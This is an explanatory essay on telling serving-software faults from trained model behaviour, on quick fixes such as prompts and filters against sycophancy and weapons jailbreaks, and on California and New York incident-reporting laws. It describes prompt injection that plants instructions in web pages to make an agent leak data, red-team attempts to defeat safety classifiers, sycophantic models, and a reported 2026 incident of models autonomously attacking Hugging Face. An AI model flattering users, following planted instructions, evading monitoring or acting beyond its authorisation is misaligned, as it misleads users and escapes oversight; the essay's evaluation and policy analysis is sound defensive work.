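The same weights should behave in nearly the same way wherever they run, so the most useful test of whether training caused a failure is to run them on another service. In August 2025, the routing bug affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak on Anthropic's own service, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Someone who sent the same few thousand requests through all three would have had good evidence that training wasn't the cause.

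| Comparison | Trained behavior | Software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights on other hardware | Appears on both | Usually appears on one |
| Same model through the API instead of the app | Usually appears in both | Disappears if the fault is in the app |
| Same weights with an older version of the software | Remains | Disappears if the newer version introduced it |

An app has its own system prompt, so a behavior that appears in the app but not through the API may still come from training. Grok's trained tendencies, for example, may have produced antisemitic posts only under certain instructions, in which case the posts would also disappear through an API without those instructions. The tester should therefore send the app's full system prompt through the API, if it is public.

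Some difference between serving programs is normal even when nothing is broken. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models with six serving programs, keeping the weights, settings and hardware the same. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, while another model's score varied by less than 0.1 points. Some of the differences came from the programs' default settings for processing scores, which are choices as much as errors. The choice of program also changed how often one model gave in to prompts designed to defeat its safety training, by up to 8.9 percentage points, so what looks like poor safety training may also depend on the software.

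Engineers can go further and compare the calculations inside two programs. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied 70 resolved faults in vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, that made answers worse without causing an error message. Developers had switched individual settings on and off in more than 60% of cases, and compared the results with another program in about half. The researchers automated this comparison. At each component of the model they calculate

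$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert}$$

where $X_T$ is the result from the suspect program, $X_R$ is the result from a trusted one at the same precision, and $Y_R$ is the trusted program's result at full precision. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The denominator measures ordinary rounding error. If that error is 0.01 and the suspect program is off by 0.011, the ratio is 1.1 and probably harmless. If the suspect program is off by 0.5, the ratio is 50. The first component where the ratio jumps and stays high is the likely source of the fault. On a set of real faults, the system identified the right component at the first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30.

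Random sampling makes finished text harder to compare, because even a model that is working correctly gives different answers to the same question. Karvonen and colleagues make both programs use the same random numbers, after which more than 98% of tokens match. They tested the method on an invented bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random among the top candidates. The method detected the bug easily in one model, but in another it caught the mildest version only when the evidence was combined differently.

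Outsiders can run these checks only if they have the weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a statistical comparison of finished answers to test commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove a bug, since a provider may have compressed the model on purpose to save money. The makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok keep the current weights private, so only they can make the direct comparison for those models.

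Software faults are easier to diagnose than flattery, largely because engineers can calculate what a token's score should be but not exactly how much praise a business plan deserves. Code changes also have dates and can be undone separately. An engineer who can reproduce an error may be able to trace it to one file by restoring the previous version to see whether the error disappears, then putting the new version back to see whether it returns. Doing the same with a reward signal would mean training the model again.

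### Why early reports look alike

To users, a software fault can look like a less capable model. Gu and colleagues describe a bug in vLLM that made Google's Gemma 3 score nearly 30% lower on a common benchmark. The software misapplied a mechanism that limits how much of the earlier text some parts of the model can use. In one word problem, the model correctly calculated that three items cost $15, $3 and $2, but then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15. Developers spent months misdiagnosing the bug.

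Reports that a model "got worse" also come both from users affected by a fault and from users who got a run of poor responses by chance. During Claude's routing bug, about 70% of Claude Code users had no misrouted messages, though some of them may have been affected by one of the other two bugs. Some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save money when demand was high. Anthropic denied ever doing so, and the three documented bugs are enough to explain the complaints.

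Sometimes a wave of complaints has no single cause. In the autumn of 2025, users reported that OpenAI's Codex had deteriorated, and a team spent a week solely on testing possible explanations. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small faults but no large one that could explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in token selection made answers switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary when the context is nearly full. Tests confirmed that quality fell with each summary.

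OpenAI made complaints easier to trace by linking each one to the hardware that had handled the conversation, and required its employees to use the same setup as the public. Anthropic announced a similar change for its staff six months later, after its internal version of Claude Code had helped hide a bug.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a user describes a fault that even that investigation missed. OpenAI had introduced it into Codex on September 30, 2025, with a change meant to make the program more secure, and it was still there when the team published its findings a month later. On January 8, 2026, the user sent OpenAI the cause, steps to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

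## The case for quick surface fixes, and the case against relying on them

Finding the cause of a fault can take months, as it did with the bug that a user eventually traced in Codex, and people keep using the chatbot in the meantime. A developer that can reduce bad answers now has good reason to do so before it knows their cause. Critics of surface fixes can accept this and still worry that the developer will then stop looking for the cause.

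### Reasons to patch first

Suppose a fault produces 10,000 harmful answers a day and a lasting repair takes 30 days. A patch that stops half of them from the first day prevents 150,000 harmful answers before the repair is ready. OpenAI seems to have reasoned this way about GPT-4o's flattery. Aidan McLaughlin called the prompt edit "our first fix" in a message quoted by Willison (2025), and OpenAI began the rollback the next day.

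A developer can also undo a prompt edit without losing anything else. Anthropic removed only one instruction when it dropped the length limit from Claude Code, whereas OpenAI lost a whole update, including fresher training data, when it rolled back GPT-4o. Outsiders can also read a published instruction directly, unlike a change to billions of weights, and can sometimes delete it to see what happens, as with the goblin line in Codex.

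For a minor fault, a patch may be enough, because retraining is slow and has its own risks. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, note that nobody has established a training fix for sycophancy, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it. A retrained model can also get worse at something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model, trained to flatter less, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of threatening hate speech. The training against flattery may not have caused this, but users got both changes together.

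### How the protection of several layers adds up

Developers often defend a surface fix as one layer among several, an approach known as defense in depth. OpenAI describes a "multilayered defense stack" against prompt injection. One layer trains the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages or emails. Another is a software restriction on the browsing tool. Once the model has used a connected source such as the user's email, the tool can open only stored copies of web pages, so the model can't leak private data by contacting a live site. This restriction still works if the training fails and the model follows the planted instructions.

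The arithmetic of layers is attractive. Let $r$ be the share of answers that are bad without any fix, $m_1$ the share of those that remain despite an instruction, and $m_{2|1}$ the share of the remaining ones that a filter misses. The share of answers that are bad and reach users is

$$r \times m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

Suppose that 2% of answers are bad, an instruction cuts this tenfold and a filter stops 90% of the rest. Then $0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$, or 0.02%. If the filter stops only half of what the instruction missed, the result is 0.1%. In a million answers:

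| | Filter stops 90% of the rest | Filter stops half of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers with no fix | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| After the instruction | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After the filter | 200 | 1,000 |

A filter that scores 90% in its own test can easily end up in the right-hand column. Suppose 16,000 of the 20,000 bad answers are blatant and 4,000 are subtle. The instruction and the filter, each used alone, stop all the blatant answers and half the subtle ones, for a total of 18,000, or 90%. When the developer uses both, only 2,000 subtle answers get past the instruction, and the filter catches half of them. That leaves 1,000 bad answers, five times the 200 a developer would expect from multiplying the two 10% miss rates.

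A developer should therefore test the filter on answers the model produced with the instruction in place, and should prefer layers that work in different ways. An instruction and safety training both depend on the model understanding the request, so one misunderstanding can defeat both. OpenAI's limit on browsing doesn't depend on the model's understanding.

### What instructions achieve

FIGS provides the best recent measurements of how an instruction affects a trained tendency. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a program plays a user who pushes for agreement or praise. The simulated user sends five messages, adapting each to the chatbot's last reply, and another language model judges the conversation. The judge checks for sycophancy in 390 scenarios and for coldness in the other 110. A chatbot counts as cold if it ignores or distorts what the user has said about their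 feelings or situation, or overrides their choices.

The researchers tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and again with one that told the model to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but coldness rose in all eight as well. They then wrote a balanced prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. The figures for two of those models are:

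| Model and system prompt | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy instruction cut sycophancy almost ninefold in these two models, close to the tenfold cut used in the arithmetic above. The balanced instruction cut it by a factor of 2 to 3.5 across the four models. With a threefold cut and the 90% filter, 0.07% of answers would be bad and reach users.

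The scenarios behind the table are deliberately difficult. The researchers built each one twice and, where they could, kept the version on which a DeepSeek model had failed, so the rates don't estimate how often these models flatter people in everyday use.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to change but have "a more limited impact" than post-training. The FIGS results suggest that this claim is too general. OpenAI's training fix cut its sycophancy score by a factor of about 2.8 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, less than the accuracy instruction achieved for Gemini and GPT-6 Astra. The tests and models differ, so this doesn't prove that instructions are stronger. But a good instruction can evidently have a large effect on a model that follows instructions well, and the two lines OpenAI wrote over a weekend for GPT-4o may not have been a fair test of system prompts.

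It is less clear whether the effect lasts. In FIGS, 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would miss nearly all of them. The accuracy instruction remained effective over the five replies. On average, models abandoned a sound position under pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios with the ordinary prompt and 5% with the instruction.

Prompting can delay sycophancy, but someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks, as Allan Brooks did, will outlast the delay. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) measured how many turns pass before a model adopts the user's view. Giving the model a third-person persona increased that number by up to 63.8% in debates, and explicitly instructing it not to be sycophantic increased it by up to 28% when users pressed an unethical request. At the higher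 figure, a model that used to give way after three turns would give way after about five, which is still a short conversation.

The effect may weaken because the system prompt stays the same length while the rest of the context grows and increasingly consists of the user's insistence and the model's own concessions. A developer can repeat the instruction before each of the user's messages, as *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) does before each challenge to the model's answer. It is unclear whether this would have helped in a conversation as long as Brooks's, since neither FIGS nor the persona experiment covers one that long.

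### What filters achieve

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for filters. It trains its "constitutional classifiers" to recognize requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It generates artificial training examples for them from a written set of rules called a constitution.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the first practical version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). With it, the model refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and cost 23.7% more to run. The sample was small, but the added cost alone was enough to make a company hesitate.

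*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that needs much less compute and had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. That is 500 refusals per million requests, compared with about 3,800 at the earlier rate. Some of the 500 may be correct refusals of users who were asking about weapons. The researchers measured the rate by running the filter on real traffic without blocking what it flagged. Any developer can do the same with little effort to learn how many people a new filter would annoy.

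The new filter needs one-fortieth of the computing of an intermediate version, which needed about 50% more than the first. If the first version's 23.7% overhead also applies here, the new filter adds a little under 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

Part of the saving comes from using two stages. A detector that needs very little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. The system refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so whatever the first stage misses reaches the user. The two stages together therefore catch less than either would alone, which is the opposite of defense in depth. If the first stage catches 99% of bad exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for using less compute and refusing fewer harmless exchanges, and sets the first stage to flag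 exchanges very readily. In the version before the final one, that stage passed on about 10% of all traffic.

The second stage does combine layers usefully, by pairing two detectors. One is a separate language model that reads the text. The other, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of numbers inside the chatbot's own network while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two pick up partly different signals and are harder to defeat together than either is alone, which is direct evidence for choosing layers that fail on different inputs.

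The newer filters also judge an answer together with the question, which a filter would have needed to do to catch Tay's "It was made up". In Anthropic's tests, people trying to defeat the older filters found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, while those testing the first filter to read both found 2 in 226,000. The second rate is about half the first, but even at the old rate, chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence for the final system is stronger, because after more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody had found a method that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

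These results don't carry over to every fault. Experts can define help with a nuclear weapon fairly precisely, but people disagree about what counts as flattery. When human raters scored the FIGS conversations for sycophancy, their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A filter trained on such judgments would block many answers that a reasonable person finds merely kind. An instruction is therefore a better tool than a filter for flattery, though filters work better for threats or weapons.

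### Cases the patch's authors did not see

One objection is that a patch covers only the cases its developers already knew about. Microsoft's lists for Zo and OpenAI's list of creatures both had this weakness.

A developer can reduce the problem by writing a general rule and generating examples from it, as Anthropic does, so that the filter also learns wordings that no user has sent. The accuracy instruction in FIGS wasn't written for one scenario either, and it worked across topics from health to religion. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defense is perfect, and skilled testers outside the official program did defeat one of the intermediate filters, with a lot of effort. In FIGS, failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology, so a company whose engineers tested an instruction only on technical questions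 would overestimate how well it works.

Retraining has the same weakness, because the developer also has to choose the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues found harmful behavior that had almost vanished on the usual test but came back when the system prompt asked for code. The objection is therefore a reason to test any fix on unfamiliar cases, but only a weak reason to prefer retraining.

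### Side effects

Patches can do damage that the people who write them don't notice, like Zo's snubs to Muslim and Jewish teenagers or the 3% drop that followed Claude Code's length limit. The coldness in FIGS is a particularly awkward example because it comes from following the instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a user who insists the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for believing it. A chatbot that lectures this user on physics avoids flattery but ignores why they are upset.

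The new failures were also more serious than the remaining ones. With the accuracy instruction, 93% of the conversations that were still sycophantic got the mildest failing score, while 51% of the cold conversations got one of the two worst scores. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have called the instruction a clear success.

The balanced prompt avoided most of this harm, so the side effect came from one instruction, not from instructions in general. But the researchers could write the balanced prompt because they had already thought of coldness and built a test for it, and they adjusted the prompt by hand until it did well on that test. It may do less well in ordinary use. This procedure would also miss a side effect that nobody has thought to measure, which is a good reason to keep patches easy to remove and to ask users what has changed.

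### The same weights somewhere else

A line that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't affect people who use the same model through another company's app, where the model may still be just as flattering. The fault then seems to be fixed because the journalists and researchers who complained were using ChatGPT.

A developer can solve part of this problem by putting the patch where all the traffic passes. Microsoft's filters for OpenAI's models work on API requests, and xAI adds some text to requests made through its API. A good filter adds only around 1% to costs, so developers can afford to use it everywhere. Flattery is harder to fix this way, because a company that has written its own prompt may not want OpenAI's instructions about tone mixed into it. When the weights are public, as with Gemma or Galactica, the developer has no such place to put a patch.

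### Whether anyone keeps looking

The strongest objection to relying on surface fixes is that developers may stop working on the underlying fault. Companies often learn of a fault through complaints, and once a patch ends the complaints, staff move on to other work. The patch also falsely reassures users, who reasonably take "fixed" to mean that the tendency is gone.

A quick fix can hide a deeper problem. The workaround that Anthropic's engineers added for a token-selection bug in December 2024 hid the underlying bug for eight months. Nobody was being dishonest, but with the symptom gone, the engineers had little evidence that the cause remained.

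Zvi Mowshowitz made a related criticism of OpenAI in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He thanked the company for its account and called the information and changes "far better than nothing", but thought it had neither learned nor shared enough. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update and didn't say whether it had used training techniques other than the ones it described, so readers of its account can't tell which change to worry about next time. Interconnects traced the problem to a lax release process that had made this OpenAI's least transparent launch in a while. If that is right, neither a prompt edit nor a rollback fixes the cause, because the next update goes through the same process.

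Defenders can point out that OpenAI did investigate after patching, both for GPT-4o and for the goblins. A patch may even help an investigation, since engineers think more clearly under less public pressure. The developer can also still detect the fault after patching it. A filter records everything it blocks, so the count stays high if the model is still misbehaving. An instruction leaves no such record, but the developer can run the same weights without it on a fixed set of questions every week. If the bad answers persist, the company knows that its users are depending on the patch.

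A developer that means to find the cause of a fault will save the faulty version, its prompt and some of the conversations before changing anything, and will keep measuring the unpatched model. These steps take little effort and give a reasonable way to tell a stopgap from a cover-up. Supporters and critics of quick fixes could both approve of OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit in April 2025. They disagree about companies that make such an edit and then do nothing more, and about how outsiders would know.

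### What incident reports would reveal

California and New York have laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws define a reportable incident in the same way but differ in their deadlines:

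| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary | January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

There are four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model escaping control. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.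 Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Flattery, antisemitic posts, sexualized pictures and gibberish fit none of these. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics say California's definition also leaves out disinformation and discrimination. The lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT are harder to classify because neither law defines "loss of control", but a chatbot giving a suicidal person terrible advice isn't an obvious example of it. Replika's maker is probably exempt from both laws, which cover only developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

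An incident in July 2026 showed how high California's reporting threshold is. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts Galactica's weights. KQED reports that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. California said the attack didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York's legislators had started with a broader rule. An earlier text from the State Senate included a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

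Even when an incident qualifies, the developer doesn't have to explain much. Both laws require the report to give the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. They don't require the developer to say what caused the incident, what it changed in response or whether the weights are still the same. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, so it can patch the system, report on time and never tell the state what it found. New York's new office can make rules and might require more.

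Other parts of the laws help a little. A developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, so major retraining could leave a public record, unlike a prompt edit. But large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. The laws also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban wouldn't cover a company that falsely claimed to have stopped its chatbot from flattering users, though other laws might.

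Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, California's emergency services office. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it's unclear what consequences a report would have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports the law's approach but concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

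Outsiders will see less than the government does, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and the yearly summaries will be anonymized. Readers of California's first summary may learn how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which company patched its model and which went on to find the cause.
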